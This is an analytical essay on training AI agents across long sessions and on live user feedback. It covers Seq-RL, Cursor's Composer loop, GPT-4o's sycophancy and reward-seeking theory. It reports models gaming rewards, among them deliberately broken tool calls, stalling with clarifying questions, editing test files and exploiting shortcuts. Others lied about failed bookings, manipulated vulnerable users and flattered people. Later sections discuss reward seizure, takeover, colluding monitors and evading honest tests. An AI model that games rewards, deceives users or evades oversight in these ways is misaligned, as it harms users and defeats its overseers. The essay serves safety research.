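Scores for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not fall much, while DeepSeek's fell about 6 points on every benchmark. Of the nine gaps, only DeepSeek's on Search and SWE-Bench Pro are clearly larger than the statistical noise. The three models scored within 3.4 points of one another on SWE-Bench Pro when they started fresh, so a standard test would not have revealed the difference.

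Long sessions also made GPT-5.4 less consistent, although its average success rate barely changed. It solved 44.5 per cent of the software issues in all three runs when it started each issue fresh, compared with 36.9 per cent in long sessions. The share of issues it solved at least once stayed the same. The loss of consistency may have arisen because each run had accumulated a different history by the time it reached a given issue.

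### Saved effort and skipped checks

Every model did less work in a long session. Output fell by 20 to 60 per cent, and on GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, when the context window was still far from full. Costs fell by less, because the model has to reread a longer history. On software issues, the models opened 24 to 32 per cent fewer files and started editing sooner.

A user would want some of this reduction in effort. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had already explored the repository and lost almost no accuracy by not exploring it again. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its effort the most and made broad edits early. To accommodate those edits, it changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times from fresh starts.

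On GAIA2, the models wrote more and more Python scripts to sift through long lists without being asked to, including the contacts script that stopped at 130. Froger and colleagues examined 1,574 runs in which a script fetched records page by page. Runs succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time when the script assumed a fixed limit and 86.7 per cent when it checked that it had fetched everything. They did not adjust for the model or the task, so some of the 9.5-point difference may reflect weaker models writing careless scripts, although a limit set too low could plausibly cause failures by leaving out records.

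### Larger and smaller context windows

Long sessions hurt even when the agent keeps nearly all of its history, so discarding old history does not seem to explain the harm. Froger and colleagues repeated the software sessions with a window of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000, which let the agent keep up to about 900,000 tokens of history, and every model did worse. Compared with fresh starts, scores were lower by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro.

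With a smaller window of 32,000 tokens, even single GAIA2 tasks overflowed, and accuracy from a fresh start fell by 2 to 12 points. Two of the three models then produced more output in long sessions than in fresh ones, because they had to work out again what the summaries had dropped. Opus 4.6 was an exception to the general decline, scoring 88.4 per cent in long sessions and 82.8 from fresh starts on Search tasks with the small window. Its saved scripts may have helped, since they process records outside the window.

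Even at 200,000 tokens, summaries led the models to write out some of what they had learned to skip. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote 29 per cent as much in the two tasks before a summary as it did from a fresh start, and 46 per cent as much in the two tasks after one. Its success rate did not measurably change.

The large and small windows were tested on different benchmarks, and nobody has yet tested the full range of window sizes on one set of tasks. But the loss at 1 million tokens suggests that forgetting isn't the main problem, because the models had the history and used it badly. That is a reason to train them on that history.

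### How Seq-RL trains on a long session

Froger and colleagues call their training method Seq-RL, for sequential reinforcement learning. They started with Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and 27,000 errands in the style of GAIA2. These errands used different simulated users' accounts from those in the test.

Training on whole sessions of 20 to 50 tasks would have taken too much compute. So the researchers first had the untrained model work through part of a session until its history passed roughly 100,000 tokens, then saved the conversation, the files and the state of the apps. During training, the model starts from this fixed history eight separate times and does the next six tasks each time, without a reset between tasks. Only what it writes during those six tasks affects the update. Only about a quarter of the tasks in the saved histories had succeeded, so the model gets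 plenty of practice working with what its failed attempts left behind.

Each task first gets a score between 0 and 1:

r = 0.85 × success + 0.15 × F₂

Success is 1 or 0. F₂ gives partial credit for making the right changes, such as sending the right message, and penalises missed changes more heavily than harmful extra ones. An agent that fails a task but makes three of the four required changes, plus one harmful one, has an F₂ of 0.75 and scores about 0.11.

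The reward used in training then mixes in the later tasks:

Rᵢ = 0.85rᵢ + 0.15 × (average of rᵢ₊₁ to r₆)

No task follows the sixth, so its reward is its own score. The same reward applies to everything the model writes during a task, including any summary. Because no score exceeds 1, later tasks can add at most 0.15 to an earlier task's reward.

### One point or ten under each formula

These formulas lead to different choices between taking 1 point now and giving 10 to whoever comes next. Giving produces the higher weighted total when the next reward's weight is more than a tenth of the present one's.

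LaMer weights the next attempt at 0.6. If all three attempts happened, an agent that gave on the first would lose 1 point and gain 6, so training would favour giving on the first two attempts. The average in *Connect the Dots* favours giving even more strongly, since each later task counts as much as the present one. SkillRise would train an agent to take the point while solving a task, because later events don't affect the part of the update for solving it.

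In Seq-RL the answer depends on the position of the task, because the 0.15 is divided among all the tasks that remain:

| Position of the task | Cost of giving | Return if only the next task gains 10 points | Return if every later task gains 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
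| 6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

An action that helps only the next task is worthwhile only at the fifth position. An action that helps every remaining task equally, as writing a good script might, is worthwhile at any position except the last. Seq-RL therefore encourages lasting improvements over one-off help.

Real tasks leave much less room for sacrifice than this game because no agent can score 10 on them. An agent that gave up a certain success would lose 0.85 and gain at most 0.15 from later tasks. Even if the sacrifice turned every later task from certain failure into certain success, the agent would gain only if its chance of success on the present task fell by less than about 18 percentage points. LaMer and *Connect the Dots* reward much larger sacrifices.

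### Practice or downstream credit

Ordinary training on single tasks did not improve success in long sessions. On the GAIA2 Execution tasks, it raised Muse Glimmer-30B's success rate from 86.1 to 88.6 per cent when the model started fresh, but the rate in long sessions fell from 84.4 to 82.1 per cent. The model had little left to learn from these tasks in isolation. Over three passes through the data, its average training score rose by only 3 per cent, from 0.537 to 0.555. The same tasks were much harder after a long history, and there the average rose from 0.232 to 0.443.

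Unlike ordinary training, Seq-RL uses a long history, gives the agent several tasks in a row and credits earlier tasks for success at later ones. Froger and colleagues trained further versions to separate the effects of these differences. All of them used the same 9,600 tasks, and the scores below are success rates in long sessions.

| Training | Search | Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
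| None beyond the starting model | 87.9 | 84.4 | 25.6 |
| Single tasks, fresh start | 87.9 | 82.1 | 24.4 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 92.1 | 85.1 | 41.3 |
| Six tasks from a fresh start, with downstream credit | 90.1 | 85.1 | 36.9 |
| Six tasks after a long history, own scores only | 90.1 | 84.6 | 39.1 |
| Full Seq-RL | 92.5 | 86.3 | 42.0 |

The column for software issues is the most informative. No version had trained on software during this stage, and the starting model lost 20 points there when it worked in long sessions. Full Seq-RL recovered 16.4 points. Training on single tasks after a long history recovered 15.7, although that version did not reward actions for success at later tasks.

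The last two rows test downstream credit directly. Adding downstream credit gained 2.4, 1.7 and 2.9 points, but the statistical ranges overlap in every case, and Froger and colleagues call this limited evidence. Without downstream credit, the six-task version also scored slightly lower on all three tests than single tasks after a long history, so it isn't clear that downstream credit did more than make up for some small disadvantage of training on six tasks at once. In favour of downstream credit, the model's scores on its own tasks kept rising for longer during training when later tasks counted.

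Full Seq-RL produced 21 to 41 per cent less output than the single-task version with a long history, at about the same accuracy. The six-task version without a long history was also concise. But both concise versions had downstream credit, and Froger and colleagues report only accuracy, not output length, for the six-task version without it. The shorter output could therefore come from working on several tasks in a row or from downstream credit. A rambling answer leaves less room in the context window for later tasks, and this counts against the earlier answer only when there is downstream credit.

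After Seq-RL, the model wrote less than half as much in long software sessions as it did from fresh starts, without skipping checks. It averaged 2.7 rounds of testing per issue. Before this training, the model ran tests about once per issue and submitted more and more empty patches as the session went on.

These results fit the view that training without resets mostly corrects a mismatch, since nearly all of the improvement came from practice with long, messy histories. They are a weak test of the other view, that wider credit gives models an incentive to work toward later outcomes. Later tasks had at most 15 per cent of the weight, and the tasks did not depend on each other, so the agent had little to gain by preparing for later ones. The study also measured success and effort, not whether the agent ever accepted a worse result on one task to improve another. Comparing versions of the lake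 game with and without downstream credit would be a better test, because an agent in that game can gain by using one map to learn the buttons. The results also come from only one 30-billion-parameter model.

### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

An agent could solve every task in *No Reset* without remembering anything, but it can't in *MemoryArena*, a benchmark by He, Wang and colleagues (2026). An agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in the next. In the travel tasks, new people keep joining a trip and ask for things like dinner with someone who joined earlier. In the mathematics and physics tasks, the agent works through the steps of a proof or derivation from a research paper, and later steps use earlier results. The conversation ends with each session, so the agent starts the next one with only what its memory system kept.

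He and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5-mini with nine memory and retrieval systems, and four models that kept their full history. None completed a travel plan, and the best completed 12 per cent of the shopping tasks. Success fell as the chains grew longer. Memory systems that score almost perfectly on LoCoMo, the conversation benchmark used in most of the memory-store training, did no better overall than keeping the full history, which is a good reason to be cautious about LoCoMo scores. He and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the agents never having trained with the memory systems attached to them.

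A later test with a smaller model gave similar results. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3-8B met an average of 2.6 to 4.0 per cent of the travel requirements, whichever type of memory it used. The models tested were either small or from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

Froger and colleagues tested whether Seq-RL had taught anything general by using MemoryArena, with the full history in context and no training on its tasks. Muse Glimmer-30B's success rate on the physics problems rose from 35 to 55 per cent after Seq-RL, but fell to 25 per cent after ordinary single-task training. After Seq-RL, its progress on travel plans also rose, from 3.1 to 10.3 per cent, and it made more progress in the other two areas. The physics set has only 20 problems, so a gain of 20 points is four problems, although the researchers averaged over five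 runs. They did not report MemoryArena results for the version trained on single tasks after a long history. That version nearly matched Seq-RL on everything else, so it may well have done so on MemoryArena too.

### Shortcuts that carry over

An agent can also carry forward things its developers would want it to forget, like the trick for looking up reference solutions in the pilot run that Froger and colleagues discarded. That pilot involved no training, but if it had, the rewards for such runs would have depended surprisingly little on downstream credit.

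Suppose an agent finds such a shortcut during its first task and uses it on that task and the next five. Training would reinforce using the shortcut on all six, even if each task were credited only with its own score. Downstream credit would also reward finding the shortcut too late to use it on the same task, or making a note of it for next time. In Seq-RL that bonus is at most 0.15, so removing it would leave most of the incentive in place.

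A frozen history could make the problem worse. If the saved session already contained the shortcut, all eight continuations would start with it in context. If only some used it, those would score higher, and the update would make the model more likely to use it. If all eight used it and passed every task, their rewards would be equal and there would be no update.

For the published software runs, the researchers removed the hidden history from the repositories and cut off internet access. An agent has many more chances to find a flaw in a long session than in a single task, and once it finds one, it has a reason to keep using it. Long sessions are therefore useful for checking a training environment before any rewards depend on it.

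## Training on feedback from live use

Seq-RL and Memory-R2 train on tasks and conversations that researchers assembled, so the researchers can choose what to wipe afterwards. A company that trains a model on its customers' reactions cannot do this, because the customers keep the model's code, remember its advice and come back the next day, possibly to a model that has already changed in response to their first visit.

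In this kind of training, users respond to a deployed model's actions, and software turns their responses into rewards. The company uses these rewards to update the model, then serves the new version to the same users. How far back credit extends depends on how long the software waits for a response and which earlier actions it then rewards.

### Accepting or rejecting a suggestion

Cursor built a simple version of this loop for Tab, a feature of its code editor that predicts a programmer's next change and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

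0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

A policy gradient needs data from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore had to release the new version and collect users' reactions before it could calculate the next update, a process that took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model on similar traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the benefit came from showing them fewer bad ones.

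### Composer's five-hour loop

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues justify it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* as a way to reduce the mismatch between training and use. Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but simulating the programmer is much harder. The simulated computer also has flaws that a model can detect. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes work out that they are in a fake environment and try tricks to get a better reward.

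Each cycle starts with software in the editor that records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor's servers convert billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which the trainer uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites, including its internal benchmark, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor hasn't published the full reward formula, but *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (2026) describes signals such as whether the user followed up with changes and whether the user was happy.

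If a coding assistant tries to fix a date bug in the morning and the user complains that the dates are still wrong, the complaint can help train the version the user gets that evening. Group-relative training compares several attempts from the same starting point, but that isn't possible here because the user reacts to only one attempt. Live rewards are also noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to make progress.

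In a comparison on live traffic, the loop improved Composer 1.5 a little. Its edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Response delays also fell by 10.3 per cent, which is evidence only of a faster agent. Cursor published no underlying rates or margins of error for these figures, so the first two are modest evidence of better code.

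### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer began making invalid calls deliberately, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Training could encourage an action even though it threw that action out of the data, because the probabilities of a model's possible actions have to add up to 1. When honest attempts at hard tasks keep failing, the updates make them less likely and everything else more likely, including the discarded broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

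In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Tab can also avoid a penalty by doing nothing, but it gets more reward for making a suggestion that is likely enough to be accepted. A quirk in Composer's reward formula meant that the incentive to hold back never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

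Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users are trying to get something done and are less likely to accept work that would pass a benchmark. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The argument depends mostly on that condition, which did not hold in the case of the clarifying questions. Cursor's way of scoring users' reactions had taught the model to stall, and employees had to notice a falling statistic and fix the formula.

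Neither exploit required Composer to plan beyond the current interaction. Each avoided a penalty that would otherwise have arrived soon afterwards.

### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers had already shown that training on users' approval could go badly wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held many conversations with another language model, which played the users and rated the replies. Training then reinforced the best-rated replies and discouraged the worst-rated ones.

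The model picked up harmful behaviour within a few rounds. As a therapy chatbot, it learned to encourage users to take drugs or commit violence when they wanted that encouragement. It learned to claim that bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave honest reports of it low ratings. It also learned to agree with extreme political views.

Not every therapy user would reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated that experiment with a group in which only 2 per cent of users would. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their background and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Good ratings from the other 98 per cent did little to protect the vulnerable users, because a model that can tell the two groups apart gets the highest ratings by treating them differently.

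Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

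Williams and colleagues got similar results with models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they simulated the users. They argue that the simulated ratings need to be realistic for only a small minority of users, and the 2 per cent result supports this.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, a similar problem reached the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

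According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that they can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in weights can be enough to make flattery the higher-scoring option. If a flattering answer lost 0.1 on the main reward and gained 0.3 on the ratings, it would score higher overall once the ratings made up more than a quarter of the total weight.

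The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a trial seemed to like it, though some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The company later called that the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

The incident confirms with real users that a reward for approval can help make a model sycophantic. OpenAI reported general flattery, not a model that singled out vulnerable users, so the incident doesn't confirm the more alarming result from the simulations. The new reward also can't be the whole explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the March version OpenAI restored was also one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman,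 had called too sycophantic. Experts told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would probably require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### The reply, the conversation and the return visit

In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could mean a longer reach of credit. Rewards from users come in three designs, which differ in how late a user's reaction can be and still change the update for a reply:

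| Reward based on | Latest event that can alter the update | Disclosed for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| The present reply | The user's rating, acceptance or rejection of it | Yes, for Tab and GPT-4o |
| The rest of the conversation | A rating several messages later | Yes, in research |
| Whether the user returns | A visit days or weeks later | Apparently not by any major laboratory |

Composer falls somewhere between the first two rows. It usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor hasn't said whether a complaint late in a session also lowers the reward for earlier replies.

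In one experiment, Williams and colleagues rewarded a model's advice using ratings from later in the conversation. A simulated user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided and came back to talk about it. Users who had gone ahead reported a good experience and gave higher ratings, which counted towards the reward for the original advice. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which led more users to go ahead. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows how a model can earn reward by changing what a person does between two messages. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps. Harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training, so the experiment leaves open whether counting ratings from further ahead makes manipulation worse.

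No major laboratory appears to have disclosed a training reward based on whether a user comes back days later. Some may still use one, since companies publish little about their rewards and Williams and colleagues cite work from 2023 on optimising chatbots for engagement.

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful, and that it doesn't aim to hold their attention. It does not describe return visits as a training reward, but they did help the sycophantic update get released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the winning version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

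Here the company is selecting among checkpoints, and a single choice applies only weak selection pressure. The choice can still matter a lot when ordinary training has already made one of the candidates sycophantic.

Rewarding return visits directly could reduce flattery or encourage it. Suppose a frank answer gets a thumbs-up 60 per cent of the time and a flattering one 70 per cent, while 50 per cent of users return after the frank answer and 45 per cent after the flattering one. Training would favour frankness if a return visit counted more than twice as much as a thumbs-up. But if 55 per cent of users returned after the flattering answer, giving return visits more weight would only make training favour flattery more.

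Return visits are also a doubtful measure of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. In either case, a model could raise its rate of return visits without making anyone better off.

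### Other systems that learn from use

Other developers have built parts of the same loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that trains a coding model on users' accepts and rejects, redeploys it to them, and tests whether its acceptance rate has risen. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, says feedback from real use drives its training runs. It gives each training sample its own reward, designed as a proxy for a statistic measured across all users. A company could use such a proxy to reward a model immediately for an outcome that takes a long time to measure. As with Carlsmith's reviewer, the update would then depend on a prediction of that outcome rather than on the outcome itself.

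Cursor has since moved on from Composer. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, and says the training data included trillions of tokens of interactions between real developers and agents. Training on a large stock of past interactions differs from updating a model every few hours on reactions to its latest version. By November 2026, Cursor was promoting Grok 4.7 on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build at the end of that month but kept Cursor's agent software. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop continued after these changes.

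Richard Sutton, the textbook's co-author, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations of it always need updating. Composer's loop is more limited because it updates one shared model in batches and tests each version before release.

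Even so, repeated updates from live use remove the last of the four boundaries, the end of the training run. If training never stops, the incentivized episode has no maximum length, and only the design of the reward limits how long after an action its results can still count toward its credit.

### How a model changes its own later training data

A deployed model can affect its future training even when every reward arrives within an hour. The coding assistant might add a helper library to a company's repository on Monday, and on Thursday a newer version of the assistant would get requests from programmers who use that library. An assistant might also get users into the habit of writing vaguer instructions, or drive away those who are hardest to please, as the recommender could in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation.

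The mathematics shows why short-range training need not teach a model to do this for gain. Let d(s) be how often situation s comes up, for instance a particular request in a particular state of the codebase. The average reward over all situations is

J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a and r is its immediate reward. Changing the weights changes the model's actions, and over time those actions change which situations come up. The gradient of J therefore has two parts:

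∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) r(s, a) + Σₛ ∇d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a)

The first part improves the model's response to situations as they arise, while the second improves the situations themselves. If each suggestion is scored only by the user's reaction to it, as in the simplified account of Tab, the update estimates only the first part.

Suppose a quick hack raises users' immediate approval from 0.80 to 0.82 but leaves repositories messier, which lowers approval of next week's work by 0.04. Short-range training counts only the immediate gain of 0.02, so it reinforces the hack even though average reward falls. It would also ignore a delayed benefit, whether from good documentation or from making users dependent on the assistant. A tidy repository inherited from an earlier version, like the inherited gifts in the daily example, does not make training favour any particular action on average.

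In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to shape later data is present but hidden. The company can reveal it without changing the reward formula, by keeping each user on one version throughout a two-week trial and then choosing the winner. Each version then benefits in the second week from its effects on users and their code in the first, so the choice rewards those effects. A model might also start with an interest in later rewards that did not come from these updates. Which kinds of reward-seeking model online training would favour is a separate question.

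Cursor's plans would link a model's actions more closely to their later effects in training. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background, return to the user every few hours or less often, and receive feedback on a complete result instead of a single edit. Credit would then cover hours of work. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A specialised model would repeatedly encounter code and habits left by its own earlier versions, whereas a general model's effects on any one codebase are a tiny part of its later training data.

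## Whether wider credit gives models long-run aims

If the coding assistant stores a note in session 1 and gets credit for a success in session 3, training has rewarded an outcome two sessions away. Whether the assistant wants session 3 to go well and whether it has anything at stake there are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. Developers can tell from the update rule whether training rewarded a later outcome. To find out whether a model wants that outcome, they have to see what it does when its usual habits would no longer bring the outcome about, or when pursuing it requires giving up something else.

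A model has something at stake if events can go better or worse for the model itself. Reward can't give a deployed model a stake if its weights are fixed, because the model no longer receives any reward. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a related distinction between choosing actions and learning from feedback. People do both at once, but an agent goes on choosing actions after its training cut-off without learning from the feedback. Live training like Cursor's complicates this, since a user's complaint changes the weights, though the result is a new version of the model. A model might have interests on other grounds, but how far credit extends wouldn't show whether it does. The danger doesn't depend on the model having interests, because a model with nothing at stake could still do harm in pursuit of a distant outcome.

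### Reward as a shaper of habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that the word "reward" misleadingly suggests something the recipient wants, when a reward only makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose a reward with the task unfinished over a finished task with no reward.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press triggers a training update. At those moments the robot is mostly processing trash and cans, so the updates strengthen its routines for spotting trash and picking it up. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because its training has never strengthened a routine for obtaining button presses.

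Turner argues that training selects for whatever goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. He is answering the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it.

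On this view, wider credit changes which habits training builds. An assistant that gets credit for later tasks will check its scripts more often and leave clearer notes, but it could do both without representing a later reward.

Anthropic describes a possible habit of this kind in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. A small fraction of the model's training tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and these tasks rewarded it for guessing common ones such as "admin123". Anthropic then tested the model in environments that had not had this flaw during training, and it tried to guess the login details in every run. The other Claude models in the test did the same, so this training run can't be the whole cause. A habit of guessing passwords would explain the result just as well as a desire for reward.

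In the comments on Turner's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that such habits often don't earn the most reward. He argued that a system that understands its situation well will tend to score higher by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he expects training to select for the former over time. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent's first training examples may not distinguish the two. The agent could learn to pursue the finished task, the reward or both, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. He claims only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

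Much depends on how often reward and the intended task diverge during training. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found Byrnes's story plausible if they diverge only when the agent seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if they always diverge slightly. For example, a model trained on human ratings can nearly always gain a little by working out what the rater will like. Turner's argument is therefore stronger for a coding agent with thorough hidden tests than for a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings. Wider credit probably strengthens Christiano's position a little, because what helps a later task varies more than what helps the present one. Fixed habits cover less of that variation, so the model gains more by predicting what graders will check.

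The learning rule may matter too. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to the same community, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's essay discusses one of these, value iteration, which passes the value of a distant reward back through every state that leads to it. After enough steps, an agent trained this way would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods, which include group-relative training, and notes that real agents never try everything.

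Language models do weaken one step of the argument. Turner's robot has settled habits before it has any notion of reward, whereas a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. The model can therefore think about reward early in training, and training can reinforce those thoughts. In 2022 Turner noted that he had not analysed this case, and he has since dropped that step.

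A model may also pick up concern for the distant future from the human writing it learned from, however far credit reaches.

### What a longer episode adds

If a model comes to want reward, or something close to it, the length of the episode affects what it has reason to do. Carlsmith imagines episodes that last a calendar month, with updates that depend on what happens up to a month after each action. Even a model that wanted reward only on its current episode would then have a reason to help seize control of the reward process, if doing so increased its reward within the month. The same model would have almost no use for that kind of power if the episode lasted five minutes.

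Carlsmith finds that training on month-long episodes still puts no direct pressure on a model to care about what happens after the month ends. Training would select against a model that gave up reward during the month to benefit the distant future, and the same holds for episodes of any length. The exception is a model that seeks reward during training so that it can serve its long-term goal later.

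Even so, Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make goals beyond the episode at least somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that changing a model's goal may require changing other parts of the network too. To pursue goals in the far future, a model also needs habits of attention, beliefs about long-term consequences and practice in reasoning about them. A model trained on month-long episodes would already have more of these. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He admits he can't justify this intuition.

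Elsewhere in the same work, Carlsmith argues that goals don't come with deadlines by default, a reason that applies to short episodes too. A model given five minutes for a mathematics problem may want it solved even if that happens after the five minutes are up. Training would penalise this goal only when it affected the model's behaviour, for example if the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century.

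He adds that a model may not measure time as its developers do. He measures episodes in calendar time, but a model may keep track of tokens, clicks or steps, and he suspects that this makes its goals more likely to extend beyond the episode. Persistent sessions could widen the mismatch. For example, an agent trained with Seq-RL might learn to care about the next five tasks, which follow immediately in training but would take two and a half weeks if a user brought two requests a week.

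Carlsmith also considers whether training could stretch a short-range goal into a long-range one. A model with a long-range goal might try to score well in training to avoid being changed, so training could favour such a goal because it raises scores. But gradient descent takes tiny steps, and each step has to raise the reward. Making a model care about satisfying its curiosity over a slightly longer period brings no benefit if the model still can't escape modification within that period. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and says no tiny change to the man's synapses would make him devoted to the far future. Carlsmith doesn't rule the process out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable.

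Wider credit could supply some of the missing steps. If developers lengthen the reach of credit in stages, each stage directly rewards looking somewhat further ahead, so the model doesn't have to make the whole change at once. Looking further ahead than the longest reach they use would still have to come from the model generalising.

### Treating a whole deployment as one episode

A model's behavior also depends on how long it believes its episode is. In the Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers, Mallen points out that taking over requires many actions, so it is a poor way to earn reward if the episode ends once the model has built a single training environment. Seizing control becomes much more viable if the model believes its whole deployment is one episode.

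A reward-seeking model may no longer receive reward once it is deployed, so it may have to guess where its episode ends. Mallen thinks it may well act as though it were still in training. If so, a model trained on long sessions with shared rewards would have more reason to assume a long episode than one trained with a reset after every task.

Mallen defines an episode by shared reward, so giving a model credit for downstream results makes the episode longer. If a model wanted reward only on its current episode, and its developers scored forty tasks together, it would care about all forty, as training had rewarded it for doing.

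This affects one of the more reassuring parts of his analysis. He expects developers to notice such models at first, partly through what he calls honest tests, in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own reward inside an isolated container and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about the current episode should accept if it believes the offer, because losing its deployment afterwards would not reduce its reward for that episode. A model that counts the coming month of work as part of its episode would lose that month's reward if it were caught today.

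When one copy of a model monitors another, Mallen expects a monitor that wants reward on its own episode to report misbehaviour, because it gains nothing by protecting the other copy. But if developers scored both copies on the finished project, the monitor would gain by not reporting a shortcut that made the project look successful.

Mallen's larger family of fitness-seekers includes models whose aims are narrower or wider than reward on the episode. A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return only for the action it is taking now. It behaves just like a model that wants reward on the whole episode if the only reward comes at the end, but differently if rewards come at several points. Under Seq-RL's formula, it would give the later tasks some weight during the first task and none during the sixth. Mallen thinks such a model might be safer, because taking over with one action is nearly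 impossible. He finds this only somewhat reassuring, since the model could still collude across separate actions.

An influence seeker wants to keep shaping the model's behaviour in deployment, even if that means less reward, so it has a reason to pass its developers' tests. Mallen warns that developers who keep training away the reward seekers they notice could end up with influence seekers, which are harder to spot.

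### Reward on this episode or on every episode

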